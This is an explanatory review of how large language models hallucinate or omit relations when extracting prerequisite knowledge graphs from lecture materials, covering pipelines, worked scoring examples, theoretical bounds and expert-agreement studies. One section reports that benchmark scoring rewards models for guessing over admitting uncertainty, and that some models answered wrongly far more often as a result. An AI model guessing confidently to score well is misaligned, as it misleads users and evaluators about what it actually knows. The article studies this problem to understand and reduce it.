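# Hallucination and reliability limits of large language models when extracting knowledge from educational materials

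## What an educational knowledge graph is and how a language model extracts one

An educational knowledge graph is a network whose nodes are the concepts of a course and whose edges are typed relations between them. Each statement in the graph is a triple, written (concept, relation, concept). *Instructor-Aligned Knowledge Graphs for Personalized Learning* (AlRabah, Kargupta et al., 2026) gives the example (merge sort, depends on, recursion). This is a prerequisite relation, a directed edge meaning that a student must learn one concept before another, in this case recursion before merge sort. Other edges mean that one concept is a part of another or a kind of it.

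Since about 2023, researchers and teachers have been building these graphs with large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to respond to instructions. They give the model slides, notes or a textbook and ask it for the concepts and the relations between them. This is fast, but the models add relations that the material does not contain and miss some that it does.

### What the graphs are for

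A student who cannot follow merge sort may not understand recursion. If a knowledge graph has a prerequisite edge between the two, software can use it to check whether recursion is the problem. In *Detecting Knowledge Gaps from Conversational AI Interactions Using Curriculum Prerequisite Graphs*, Medhat, Park and colleagues (2026) used a course graph of 54 topics and 47 prerequisite edges to sort 1,340 questions that 164 students had asked an AI teaching assistant. Topics that drew more questions also tended to be the ones students called difficult in a separate survey, with a rank correlation of 0.49 over 28 topics. This result uses only the graph's topics, so a wrong edge would not have changed it. Wrong edges would matter in the next step Medhat and colleagues plan, where software follows the edges to find the cause of a particular student's trouble.

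Knowledge graphs are also used to put topics in order. *LearnOpt* (Bose and Thomas, 2026) presents a planner for India's medical entrance examination that picks the topics expected to earn the most marks in the hours available, provided that prerequisites come first. Such a planner can schedule a topic too early if an edge is missing, or have the student study something unnecessary because of a spurious edge.

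A graph can also ground an AI tutor by giving it a fixed account of the subject. The largest recent example, from *EduGraph* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026), has 5,269 concepts and 4,882 prerequisite relations across ten Chinese school subjects. When a child gets a fraction addition wrong, the tutor can retrieve the concept behind the question, its prerequisites and the child's earlier record, and assess whether the mistake comes from a weak prerequisite. *A didactical-driven teacher assistant for a dimensional modeling course* (2026) describes a database design tutor that uses a much smaller graph of 43 concepts. The instructor curated all the relations by hand, including those between concepts that students commonly confuse.

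### Building by hand, and the first attempts to avoid it

One instructor can manage 43 concepts, but beyond that the work grows quickly because the number of possible edges rises with roughly the square of the number of concepts. In *What Should I Learn First*, by Li, Fabbri and colleagues (2018), two PhD students worked through a list of 208 topics from language technology. They judged whether learning A helps with learning B for each of the 43,056 ordered pairs, and both answered yes for only 921. For *MOOCCube*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2020) had about 100,000 concepts from a Chinese platform for online courses. That makes some 5 billion pairs, ignoring direction (the paper mistakenly prints 500 billion). They had students label a sample and then trained a classifier on those labels to handle the rest.

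People also disagree about which topics are prerequisites. The two PhD students reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. An earlier three-way labelling of the same pairs reached only 0.3. Even the better graph contained 12 pairs in which each topic was a prerequisite of the other, such as domain adaptation and transfer learning. Part of the problem is that "helps with" is a much weaker test than "must come first", so the two definitions give different answers for many edges. Teaching order also varies. Jin and colleagues compared textbooks from different publishers and found that 15.9% of comparable concept pairs within a grade come in opposite orders. Chen and colleagues (2018) add in *KnowEdu* that even experienced teachers misread how learners think about a concept, so an expert's graph can mislead the people it is for. These problems remain when a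 machine does the extraction, since researchers usually score the machine against a reference graph, meaning a graph or concept list that people made or approved.

Attempts to automate this work predate large language models. *ProPRL* (2026) traces one line of research to RefD, a 2015 measure that compares how often Wikipedia pages about each of two concepts refer to the other. If pages about merge sort often mention recursion but the reverse is rare, recursion is probably the prerequisite. Trained classifiers followed, including one tested on Coursera courses in *Prerequisite Relation Learning for Concepts in MOOCs* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2017). KnowEdu used a neural network to pick concepts out of sentences. On the MOOCCube data, the classifiers that Yu and colleagues tried scored between 0.55 and 0.69 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that the worked example below explains. Such models had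 trouble telling "related" from "prerequisite". In one case in *MOOCRep* (2021), two of them wrongly predicted a prerequisite relation between quick sort and merge sort, which have similar descriptions and share a lecture. A 2023 system by Ain and colleagues used embeddings, lists of numbers that place words of similar meaning close together, and reached an F1 of 0.40 at picking out key phrases, according to *Educational Material to Knowledge Graph Conversion* (Canal-Esteve and Gutiérrez, 2024). Language models tested the same year also scored low, and the same paper cites a best F1 of 0.38 for the open model Vicuna-13B at extracting facts from general text. But language models reduced the labour, because they need only a prompt, while a classifier needs labelled examples from the subject. In the survey table of *SciMKG* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), educational graphs from language models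 appear from 2024 on.

### From file to graph

A typical pipeline has six steps, and errors from an early step carry through to the end.

Extraction begins by converting the file to plain text, which usually preserves typed notes well but often loses or distorts diagrams and equations. Slides hold little text. The 51,939 slides that Li and colleagues collected average 66 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), so much of what the lecturer meant is in the layout or the spoken commentary. Al Farib, Meem and colleagues (2026) therefore start from video in *Evidence-Grounded Multimodal Knowledge Graph Construction for Multi-Lecture Educational Reasoning*. For three lectures on neural networks, they transcribed the speech and ran character recognition on 559 selected frames. The software found some text in 94.63% of those frames, but this figure does not show whether the text was correct,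 and they warn that accuracy depends on resolution, handwriting and diagram complexity. A relation lost during conversion becomes an omission, meaning something the material contains but the extracted graph lacks. Later steps can restore it only if the model happens to supply it from background knowledge, meaning what it learned in training.

Next, software cuts the text into chunks, which the model receives one at a time, so it can miss a relation between concepts in different chunks. The instructor behind the database-design tutor avoided arbitrary cuts by giving nearly every concept its own page and using the page's markup to set the chunk boundaries.

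The next step is to prompt the model for concepts. In the study by Medhat and colleagues, an instructor gave GPT-4 the 26 lesson files one by one and asked for the distinct teachable units in each, with a one-sentence definition. The typical fault at this step is a node too broad or too narrow to teach and test on its own. In an algorithms course, "algorithms" is too broad. A general-purpose extractor that AlRabah and colleagues ran on lecture notes produced a node that was too narrow when it turned "OPT I", a variable name from a worked example, into a concept. Jin and colleagues explicitly define a concept as the smallest unit that a teacher can teach, assess and set exercises on.

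Many pipelines add a second pass to enforce such a standard. *The WoW* (2026), which describes a corpus for training language models, uses a model to split concepts that are too broad, merge fragments of a single procedure, and remove entries that are not concepts, such as teaching methods. Lu and colleagues have three different models prune their own lists over five rounds and keep only the concepts that all three confirm. This should filter out one model's oddities but not mistakes that all three share, and such a strict vote will also discard some good concepts.

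Errors become serious when the model is prompted for relations. An unsupported triple is one that the source text neither states nor implies, whether or not it is true. A false triple is wrong about the subject matter, whatever the source says. A reversed edge links the right two concepts in the wrong direction. Even people easily reverse edges, partly because the notation is inconsistent. Li and colleagues point the arrow from the prerequisite to the concept that needs it, while AlRabah and colleagues point it the other way. A model can also get the type of relation wrong. A chapter on sorting contains merge sort, but that does not mean students must finish all of sorting before learning merge sort. Jin and colleagues therefore never treat containment as learning order.

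A model's judgement of whether one topic is a prerequisite of another depends a lot on what the prompt contains. Medhat and colleagues gave GPT-4 the definitions of two topics and asked whether one was a direct prerequisite of the other. As they describe it, the prompt did not include the lesson text, so GPT-4 relied heavily on background knowledge, and its answer could be right about the field but wrong about the course. They discarded every two-way or ambiguous answer, which removes doubtful edges but keeps mistakes the model stated clearly. They support the remaining edges by noting that representative ones match the textbook's order, but they do not report how many are wrong.

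Al Farib and colleagues keep the model much closer to the source. For each frame, it receives the image, the recognised text and the transcript from 15 seconds before to 22 seconds after. It must choose one of eight relation types and supply a quotation as evidence. Software then drops relations with unsupported evidence or a confidence below 0.55, leaving 312 of 400. I think most teachers would agree that this design is better for anyone who wants to inspect the result.

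But a genuine quotation may still not support the triple attached to it, and Al Farib and colleagues themselves caution that the check does not guarantee correctness.

After that, the pipeline merges names that mean the same thing. A duplicate node is a second node for a concept already in the graph under another name. Al Farib and colleagues merged 1,022 mentions into 172 concepts by comparing spelling, known aliases and embeddings, but still ended up with separate nodes for "weight" and "weights", and for "cost" and "loss function". "Bias" and "biases" also stayed separate, with the concept's evidence split evenly between them at 39 pieces each. Cruder rules do worse, such as AlRabah and colleagues' rule for names, which only standardises capitals and punctuation and so leaves "merge sort" and "mergesort" as two nodes. Merging too eagerly also causes errors, because every edge of either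 concept then attaches to the combined node. For example, if the graph has "merge step" as a part of "merge sort", merging the two makes merge sort a part of itself.

In the last step, assembly, software attaches each relation to the final list of concepts and drops relations whose endpoints match nothing on the list. Al Farib and colleagues lost 30 of their 312 relations this way, even though they had merged names first to prevent it. Some pipelines also test the graph's structure. Jin and colleagues add a prerequisite edge only if it creates no cycle, which catches cases where two topics each depend on the other. This test usually misses a single reversed edge, because reversing one edge rarely creates a cycle.

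### Faithful to the source, or true

Faithfulness means agreement with the source material, which is different from being correct about the subject. Ghanem and Cruz (2025), in *Fine-tuning or prompting on LLMs*, count a triple as valid if the input text expresses or justifiably implies it, and they call unsupported content hallucinated, so a hallucinated triple can be true. When Al Farib and colleagues queried their finished graph, some answers likewise contained correct background knowledge that the retrieved evidence did not support.

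Conversely, a model can be faithful to its source but wrong about the subject. This would happen if a model copied a figure caption in the paper by AlRabah and colleagues. The caption lists sorting algorithms as part of merge sort, which reverses the relation given in the main text.

Which of the two matters more depends on the use. A teacher who wants to know what the course covers needs faithfulness, but a student revising for an exam can accept true additions from outside the course. Lu and colleagues add concepts from Wikipedia and ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge, to fill gaps in the course videos.

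### A worked example

Take this invented passage from a set of lecture notes:

> Merge sort is a sorting algorithm and an example of divide and conquer. It has two parts, a splitting step that halves an array and a merge step that joins two sorted halves. Before you study merge sort, you need arrays and recursion. Recursion requires function calls, and every recursion contains a base case. Next week we cover external sorting, which requires merge sort, and backtracking, which requires recursion.

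Annotators who list only the direct relations stated there get ten triples. Two describe what kind of thing merge sort is, three identify its parts (the splitting step, the merge step and the base case), and five give prerequisites. Leaving out indirect relations is a choice, however. Merge sort needs recursion and recursion needs function calls, so an annotator could reasonably add that merge sort needs function calls.

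Suppose a model returns these nine:

| Returned triple | In the reference | Supported by the passage | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| (merge sort, is a, sorting algorithm) | yes | yes | yes |
| (merge sort, is a, divide-and-conquer algorithm) | yes | yes | yes |
| (splitting step, part of, merge sort) | yes | yes | yes |
| (merge step, part of, merge sort) | yes | yes | yes |
| (base case, part of, recursion) | yes | yes | yes |
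| (recursion, depends on, function call) | yes | yes | yes |
| (recursion, depends on, merge sort) | no | no | no |
| (quick sort, is a, divide-and-conquer algorithm) | no | no | yes |
| (pivot, part of, merge sort) | no | no | no |

$G$ is the set of triples the model returned, and $R$ is the reference set. Precision is the share of triples in $G$ that are correct, and recall is the share of triples in $R$ that the model found. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low.

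$$\text{precision}=\frac{|G\cap R|}{|G|}=\frac{6}{9}\approx 0.67 \qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|G\cap R|}{|R|}=\frac{6}{10}=0.60$$

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}\approx 0.63$$

The hallucination rate and the omission rate are the same two fractions seen from the other side:

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{|G\setminus R|}{|G|}=\frac{3}{9}\approx 0.33 \qquad \text{omission rate}=\frac{|R\setminus G|}{|R|}=\frac{4}{10}=0.40$$

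Three of the nine triples are unsupported, and two of those three are also false. The triple classifying quick sort as a divide-and-conquer algorithm is true but unsupported, because the passage never mentions it. The pivot triple is false because the pivot belongs to quick sort. The reversed edge is also false, and it counts as both a hallucination and an omission because the correct edge from merge sort to recursion is missing.

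An F1 of 0.63 overstates how well the model would serve a study planner. The model found all five of the "is a" and "part of" relations but only one of the five prerequisites, so its recall on the edges that matter for planning is 0.20.

The rates also depend on the reference being complete. If the annotators had overlooked the base case, the same nine triples would score a precision of 0.56 and a hallucination rate of 0.44, even though the passage explicitly states one of the four triples counted as hallucinations. The matching rule affects the rates too. Ghanem and Cruz offer a version of their score that treats two graphs as equivalent when their wording is more than 95% similar, which penalizes synonyms less than an exact match does.

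Published hallucination rates do not all measure the same thing. For a single graph, Ghanem and Cruz calculate the percentage of returned triples that are absent from the reference graph, so one absent triple out of two gives a rate of 50%. For a whole test set, they calculate the percentage of graphs that contain at least one such triple. A third of the merge sort graph's triples would be hallucinated, but the test-set measure would count the whole graph as hallucinated. They also replaced unusable output with an empty graph, which has no triples to count as hallucinated. As a result, the lowest hallucination rate in their main comparison, 4.78%, came from a Llama 2 model with an omission rate of 81.23%.

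## Theoretical arguments about why models add unsupported content

In the merge sort example, the true but unsupported triple about quick sort can only have come from the model's background knowledge. Several groups have proved theorems about how often a language model must make errors when it relies on that knowledge. Most of these theorems define a hallucination as a false statement, so they apply more directly to false triples than to unsupported ones.

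### Facts that appear once in training

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, study a model straight after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. They make the conditions as favourable as they can: the training documents are independent random samples, each contains at most one fact, and all the facts are true. The facts are also arbitrary, meaning nobody could work out an unseen fact from the others. Their example is a sentence about who ate a tuna sandwich, where, when and why.

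A model is calibrated if its probabilities match real frequencies. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Likewise, a calibrated language model produces pieces of information roughly as often as they occur in real text.

Real text keeps bringing up facts that the training data lacks, so a calibrated model must give some probability to statements it has never seen. It cannot tell the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, and most of that probability therefore goes to falsehoods. To estimate the amount, Kalai and Vempala use an old statistical result: the share of training facts that appear exactly once is close to the chance that the next fact will be new. If unseen statements are also equally likely to be true on average, then with at least 99% probability

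$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\ge\;\text{share of facts seen once}-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|}-\frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training documents. If half of all sandwich facts appear once, about half of the sandwich sentences that the model generates will be false.

The bound is informative only where false statements vastly outnumber true ones. *Innovation* (2026), a later paper on the theorem, states the same condition, that a calibrated model must hallucinate if the probability of unseen facts exceeds the error term. Prerequisites fall far short of this condition. In Li and colleagues' annotations, 921 ordered pairs of topics are prerequisites and 42,135 are not, which makes the third term alone about 6.6. The bound is therefore below zero and does not rule out any hallucination rate.

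Most textbook prerequisites appear in many documents, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate on facts that appear repeatedly in its training data. But repetition does not guarantee reliability. Models have been notorious for inventing references, even though published articles are usually mentioned several times online. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be one cause.

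### Generating is harder than judging

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, widen the argument to errors of every kind. They divide all plausible statements into a valid set $V$ and an error set $E$, and set up a yes-or-no test. Half of the test items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are random errors. Any language model can take this test if one counts a statement as accepted whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. They prove that

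$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error, $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ is the share of the test it gets wrong, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which pretraining tends to keep small. If the last two terms are near zero, a model that gets 10% of the test wrong generates errors at least 20% of the time.

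The proof considers the two ways a model can fail the test. If the model accepts a false statement, it must give that statement a probability above $1/|E|$, which is at least twice the statement's weight in the test, and it will generate the statement at that rate. If the model rejects valid statements, a good deal of the probability in real text lies below the cut-off, and the same is true for a calibrated model. Valid statements below the cut-off can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of this probability, so the rest goes to errors.

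This result covers prompts and "I don't know" answers, which the 2023 theorem left out. It also yields a similar bound for arbitrary facts. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should be wrong on at least about 20% of birthdays.

### Scores that reward guessing

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to remove such errors. Kalai and colleagues think many survive because of how developers score the results. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains. They report an example in the *Nature* version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). On a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions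 correctly than GPT-5-mini, but it also made far more errors, answering over three quarters of the questions wrongly.

The same arithmetic works for triples. Suppose a right triple earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $L$ points, and leaving it out scores 0. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for including the triple is

$$p-L(1-p),\qquad\text{which is positive when}\qquad p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

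With no penalty, any chance above zero justifies including the triple. With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 3/4. (The 2025 version misprints the penalty for this threshold as 2.) Here are four invented candidates:

| Chance that the triple is right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 30% | 0.30 | −1.80 |

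Without a penalty, the model should return all four, for an expected 2.6 points. With the penalty, it should return only the top two, for an expected 0.8 points, compared with −1.6 for all four.

The usual measures for extraction contain hidden thresholds of this kind. Recall never falls when a model adds a triple, so a system tuned for recall alone should return everything. F1 is stricter, but less so than one might expect. The merge sort graph had six correct triples out of nine, against a reference of ten, for an F1 of 12/19. Adding one more triple with probability $p$ of matching the reference changes the expected F1 to

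$$\frac{2(6+p)}{10+10}$$

This is an improvement whenever $p$ is above 6/19, or about 32%, so a developer who tunes for F1 would keep some triples that are more likely to be wrong than right.

In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of telling models the penalty for a mistake. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, worse than if they had answered nothing. I don't expect an instruction such as "return only triples you are 75% sure of" to produce a 75% threshold.

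It worked better to have the model answer twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. With a stated penalty of 1, this check raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, it lowered the score from 0.49 to 0.42, which gives a developer who looks only at accuracy a reason to reject it. The questions came without a source text, so these numbers do not transfer to extraction.

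### The claim that hallucination is inevitable

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves a broader result with fewer statistical assumptions. It treats a language model as a computable function from input strings to output strings and assumes that each input has exactly one correct output. It defines any other output as a hallucination.

Their proof uses a diagonal argument. It starts with a table that has a row for every model at every stage of its training and a column for every possible input. It then constructs a ground truth that differs from the first row's answer in the first column, from the second row's answer in the second column, and so on. Every model in the table is therefore wrong on at least one input. A variation makes every model wrong on infinitely many inputs.

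Xu and colleagues also prove that, for any model, some computable ordering exists on which the model keeps getting new pairs wrong, however many comparisons it has already seen. But they construct this ordering to defeat that particular model. Course prerequisites aren't chosen that way, so the theorem gives no reason to expect reversed edges in a real course's prerequisite graph.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but argue that it matters little in practice, because an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny total probability. A model could fail on every input longer than some enormous length, which is infinitely many inputs, and users might still never type one. They prove that enough good training data and a suitable algorithm can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as one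 likes, given some knowledge of how long inputs tend to be. They conclude that real models fail because of their data or algorithm, though their proof does not show that anyone has enough data.

Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise answers "I don't know" never hallucinates. Their own bound does not rule out this program because the program is badly calibrated. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* makes the same point for general readers, explaining that a model can abstain when it is uncertain. In extraction, however, abstaining means leaving out content. A model that always returns an empty graph adds nothing unsupported but omits everything, and Ghanem and Cruz's Llama 2 model came close to this.

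Another reply, Bowen Xu's *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025), objects that real inputs and outputs have limited length, so the number of cases is finite, and that many questions have more than one acceptable answer. The second objection is strong for course graphs, since careful annotators produce different graphs from the same material. Xu still thinks some hallucination is inevitable, but for a different reason: a system that generalizes beyond its past experience will sometimes do so wrongly. Training a second model to detect the errors does not remove this problem, because the detector also has to judge cases it has never seen. Entailment checks, which automatically test whether a passage implies a triple, have the same problem.

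### How far the theorems reach

None of these results gives an error rate for extraction. The statistical bounds on arbitrary facts concern recall from memory, whereas an extraction model is given the text. For this case, Kalai and Vempala find "no clear statistical argument" that hallucinations must occur, because anyone who can check the output against the source can filter out the mistakes. Xu and colleagues consider their main theorem inapplicable when a system receives outside knowledge about the right answers. However, Kalai and Vempala note earlier studies showing that models add material when they summarise or translate a supplied document, even when instructed to use only that document.

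The inequality about generating and judging can be adapted to extraction, because $E$ may be any set of plausible outputs. If the prompt contains a passage, $E$ can be the set of triples that the passage does not support. For a model that had learned only from faithful extractions, the rate of unsupported triples would be tied to how badly it separates supported triples from unsupported ones. This separation is easy when the passage states a relation explicitly, so the bound is weak there, but both the model and a person may judge badly when the passage only hints at the relation. Kalai and Vempala's filter also fails on such relations, because it needs someone who can tell whether the source supports the output.

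Some pipelines also bring the task closer to recall. Medhat and colleagues, for example, left the lesson text out of the prompt that asked for prerequisites. A model has ample opportunity to learn that merge sort uses recursion, because this fact is repeated in the training data and has reasons behind it. A particular lecturer's choice to postpone recursion until after merge sort is closer to an arbitrary fact, and may not appear in the training data at all. I therefore expect a model's background knowledge to be much more reliable about the subject than about the course.

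The argument about guessing applies most easily to extraction. Kalai and colleagues point out that it also holds for models with search, because the scoring still rewards a guess when the search doesn't settle the question. An extraction model is in the same position when a passage doesn't specify a relation.

### Why extraction still needs background knowledge

Teaching material leaves many relations open. Take this invented slide:

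> Merge sort: split, sort each half, merge. T(n) = 2T(n/2) + O(n). Stable. Needs extra memory.

A slide on merge sort might leave out recursion because the class covered it three weeks earlier and the lecturer can say "as before" aloud. Lecturers omit most prerequisites in the same way, since they take them for granted and use slides for new material. A model that returns only what is written on the slide will find the splitting and merging steps but miss (merge sort, depends on, recursion), the edge a study planner needs most.

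A reader who knows the subject sees recursion in the words "sort each half" and again in the formula. It is harder to say whether the slide *implies* the edge, because what a text implies depends on what its reader already knows. A model also can't simply exclude its background knowledge, because it needs that knowledge to interpret the formula.

But a model that uses its own knowledge to infer recursion as a prerequisite will also infer others: arrays, linked lists, O-notation, and the master theorem, a rule for solving formulas like the one on the slide. Arrays and O-notation are probably right. Linked lists are unnecessary if the course sorts only arrays. The master theorem may come a week later, with merge sort as its first example, in which case the edge should run the other way for this course. Letting a model infer prerequisites freely therefore adds false edges along with useful ones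 that it would otherwise miss.

### Whether an unstated truth is an error

Researchers who build knowledge graphs from text usually count a true statement as an error if the source text does not contain it. Tiwari, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Aware Prompting for Knowledge Graph Construction from Text*, illustrate this with a sentence about Albert Einstein's birth in Ulm and the theory of relativity. A triple giving Einstein's nationality as Swiss is true, but the sentence does not mention it, so they class the triple as a hallucination. They consider such additions especially damaging in medicine, law and science.

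Their system illustrates how this choice affects implicit relations. It collects triples from three different prompts, one of them deliberately loose to find more, and then filters the results. The first filter accepts a triple only if at least two prompts produced it and both concept names match words in the text. Tiwari and colleagues added the second condition because separate prompts can produce the same plausible triple even when it isn't in the text. The rule is sensible for biographies, but on the merge sort slide it would reject the edge to recursion however many prompts produced it.

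In *GraphMERT*, Belova, Xiao and colleagues (2025) also want every triple to be traceable to a source, and they advise against using graphs generated by language models in high-stakes fields, including education. Their evidence comes from papers about diabetes, where their small specialised model scored 69.8% on a measure of factual accuracy, against 40.2% for Qwen3-32B, a general language model. This is a good reason to distrust Qwen3-32B on diabetes, but it is weak evidence about an introductory algorithms course, because the relations there are far better known.

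The best argument for strictness in a course is that the graph should match what that course's teacher teaches. The teacher can then check every edge against a slide, and students don't spend time on topics the course never uses.

The opposite view is that the graph should mirror the subject. A student who does not understand recursion will struggle with merge sort whether or not a slide mentions the dependency, so a true edge improves the graph even if it did not come from the materials. Bowen Xu's general argument supports this view. A system that has learned that 1+1=2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself should be able to work out twice one without being told the answer. An output that goes beyond the training data may also be true, but the training data alone cannot show whether it is.

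The choice can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a course has ten prerequisite edges, and the slides state only two of them. One model returns just those two. Another returns those two plus ten inferred edges, six of which are correct.

| Model | F1 against all ten edges | F1 against the two stated edges |
|---|---|---|
| Returns stated edges only | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Also infers edges | 0.73 | 0.29 |

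The ten guesses add six right edges and four wrong ones, so they are worth having only if a wrong edge does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does good. Kalai and colleagues treat small mistakes in a study aid as minor compared with overstating how much weight an elevator can carry. That seems right when a wrong edge only makes a student read an extra page, but it does more harm when it keeps a student from moving on to the next topic.

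I think it is sensible to keep both kinds of edge and label them. A teacher can use the edges with a supporting quotation to see what the slides cover, and a study planner can use the inferred ones too. The label does not separate the six good guesses from the four bad ones, so someone who knows the course still has to check the inferred edges.

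## Tests against concept lists and relations made by experts

The theorems give no error rate for extraction, so researchers have to measure one. Usually, experts list a course's concepts or relations, and researchers run a model on the same course and count the matches. The resulting precision, recall and F1 scores measure how closely the model agrees with those experts. These scores are a less reliable measure of the model's errors when experts disagree with one another.

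### How often experts agree about prerequisites

The kappa of 0.3 mentioned earlier comes from *TutorialBank* (2018), a collection of material for learning language technology. To measure agreement, its annotators judged, for 25 topics, whether understanding one would help with another, answering "no", "somewhat" or "yes". The full set of annotations contains 33 pairs in which each topic is a prerequisite of the other, such as backpropagation and gradient descent. For their 0.7, Li and colleagues used a yes-or-no question and told annotators to consult standard university curricula in unclear cases.

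*R-VGAE* (2020) describes a larger version of this reference, with 322 concepts, on which two PhD students reached a kappa of 0.63. *Unsupervised Cross-Domain Prerequisite Chain Learning using Variational Graph Autoencoders* (2021) adds two more subjects, with a kappa of 0.64 for computer vision and 0.80 for bioinformatics. By the usual convention, anything above 0.6 is "substantial" agreement. But when almost all pairs are non-prerequisites, kappa is close to the F1 that one annotator would get if scored against the other, and an F1 of 0.63 would be unimpressive for a model.

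The 322-concept reference also counts an edge if either student marked it, which gives 1,551 edges. With a kappa of 0.63 over all 103,362 ordered pairs, about 830 of those edges must come from only one student. On average, each student's own list would contain about 73% of the combined reference. The lists were combined so that a learner could see every possible prerequisite and tick off the ones already known. This makes sense for learners, but it lowers a model's recall for omitting edges that one of the two students also rejected.

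These annotators judged pairs from their knowledge of the field. Alzetta, Galluccio and colleagues (2020), in *Digging Into Prerequisite Annotation*, studied a task closer to extraction, in which five experts read a textbook chapter on networking and marked the prerequisites that the text expresses. Together they marked 845 pairs:

| Experts who marked the pair | Pairs |
|---|---|
| All five | 25 |
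| Four | 46 |
| Three | 83 |
| Two | 214 |
| One | 477 |

More than half of the pairs still had only one expert's support after the experts rechecked the pairs that nobody else had marked. Pooling these counts over all ten pairings of experts gives an F1 of about 0.34 for one expert against another.

When experts revised an annotation, their most common reason was that one of the two terms, such as "channel" or "system", was not really a concept of the subject. Some edges linked concepts too far apart, and some ran in the wrong direction. Others came from the expert's background knowledge rather than the chapter, so experts, too, add unsupported triples even when the task is to stick to the text.

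Better instructions help annotators agree on concepts. *Concept Annotation for Intelligent Textbooks* (2020) describes a step-by-step procedure for marking the concepts in an information retrieval textbook, and agreement between annotators rose as they worked.

### Yes-or-no tests on pairs of concepts

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Concept Graph Recovery and Question Answering*, ran an early test of language models against these references. They gave each model the names of two concepts and asked whether learning the first would help in understanding the second. GPT-4 had an overall F1 of 0.777 across the three subjects, compared with 0.707 for GPT-3.5 and 0.696 for Llama 2. The best older classifier, which was trained on labelled pairs, reached 0.747. GPT-4, which needed no labels, and that classifier had nearly equal accuracy, at 0.746 and 0.745.

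These scores look better than the graph they would produce. The published accuracy and F1 figures for language technology are compatible only if at least 48% of the test pairs are prerequisites. In the full reference, 1.5% are. Suppose the test is split evenly and its non-prerequisites are typical. The figures for GPT-4 then imply the following for all 103,362 pairs:

| Prompt | F1 on the test | Prerequisites accepted | Other pairs accepted | Edges in the reference | Edges outside it |
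|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0.79 | 91% | 39% | about 1,400 | about 39,000 |
| Reason step by step first | 0.65 | 50% | 3% | about 780 | about 3,400 |

The direct prompt scores higher on the test, but fewer than 4% of the edges in the resulting graph would match the reference, compared with about 19% for the step-by-step prompt. The step-by-step prompt's tendency to answer "no", which Yang, Yang and colleagues treat as a drawback, is probably an advantage when building a whole graph by asking about every pair. They did not ask about every pair when they built their own graph, partly because of the cost.

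Adding lecture text to the prompt significantly lowered Llama 2's score, while adding the opening paragraph of each concept's Wikipedia page raised it. Yang, Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to noise and length. The annotators also had not worked from those lectures, so the lecture text was not the standard for a right answer. This test measures background knowledge of the subject, and it cannot detect unsupported triples because it has no source text to check them against.

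The same paper introduces TutorQA, a set of 500 questions about language technology. One part has 100 questions on whether it would help to study one given concept before another, and the right answer is "yes" for half of them. GPT-4 alone got 52% right with an F1 of 0.68, about what a program would get by always answering "yes". When it could query a concept graph that GPT-4 had produced earlier, it got 94% right. The questions were meant to require the graph, so the gain mostly shows that the model could look things up in it.

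Other TutorQA questions require a learning path as the answer. A concept in the path counts as correct if its embedding is similar enough to that of a concept in the reference answer. The scoring ignores order, so a path with the right concepts in reverse order would get full marks.

### When experts prefer the output to the reference

The reference list used to score extracted concepts may itself be poor, though concept lists should be easier to score than prerequisites because they have no direction to get wrong. In *Examining GPT's Capability to Generate and Map Course Concepts and Their Relationships*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2025) took 100 courses from XuetangX, the Chinese platform behind the MOOCCube data. They asked three GPT models for at least 30 concepts per course and scored the results against MOOCCube's lists, which come partly from neural networks and partly from people.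 They tried six prompts, ranging from the course name alone to a version that added an example, a description, related concepts and the subtitles of the course videos.

Four experts who knew the courses then rated samples of the concepts from 1 to 5 for relevance and accuracy. The samples covered 200 concepts for each combination of model and prompt. These are the results for the longest prompt:

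| Source of the concepts | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 67.5 | 39.3 | 46.4 | 3.21 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.0 | 19.4 | 15.3 | 3.28 |
| GPT-4o | 17.9 | 21.4 | 18.6 | 3.57 |
| TF-IDF, a word-frequency method | 16.3 | 2.6 | 4.4 | not rated |
| The reference list itself | | | | 2.68 |

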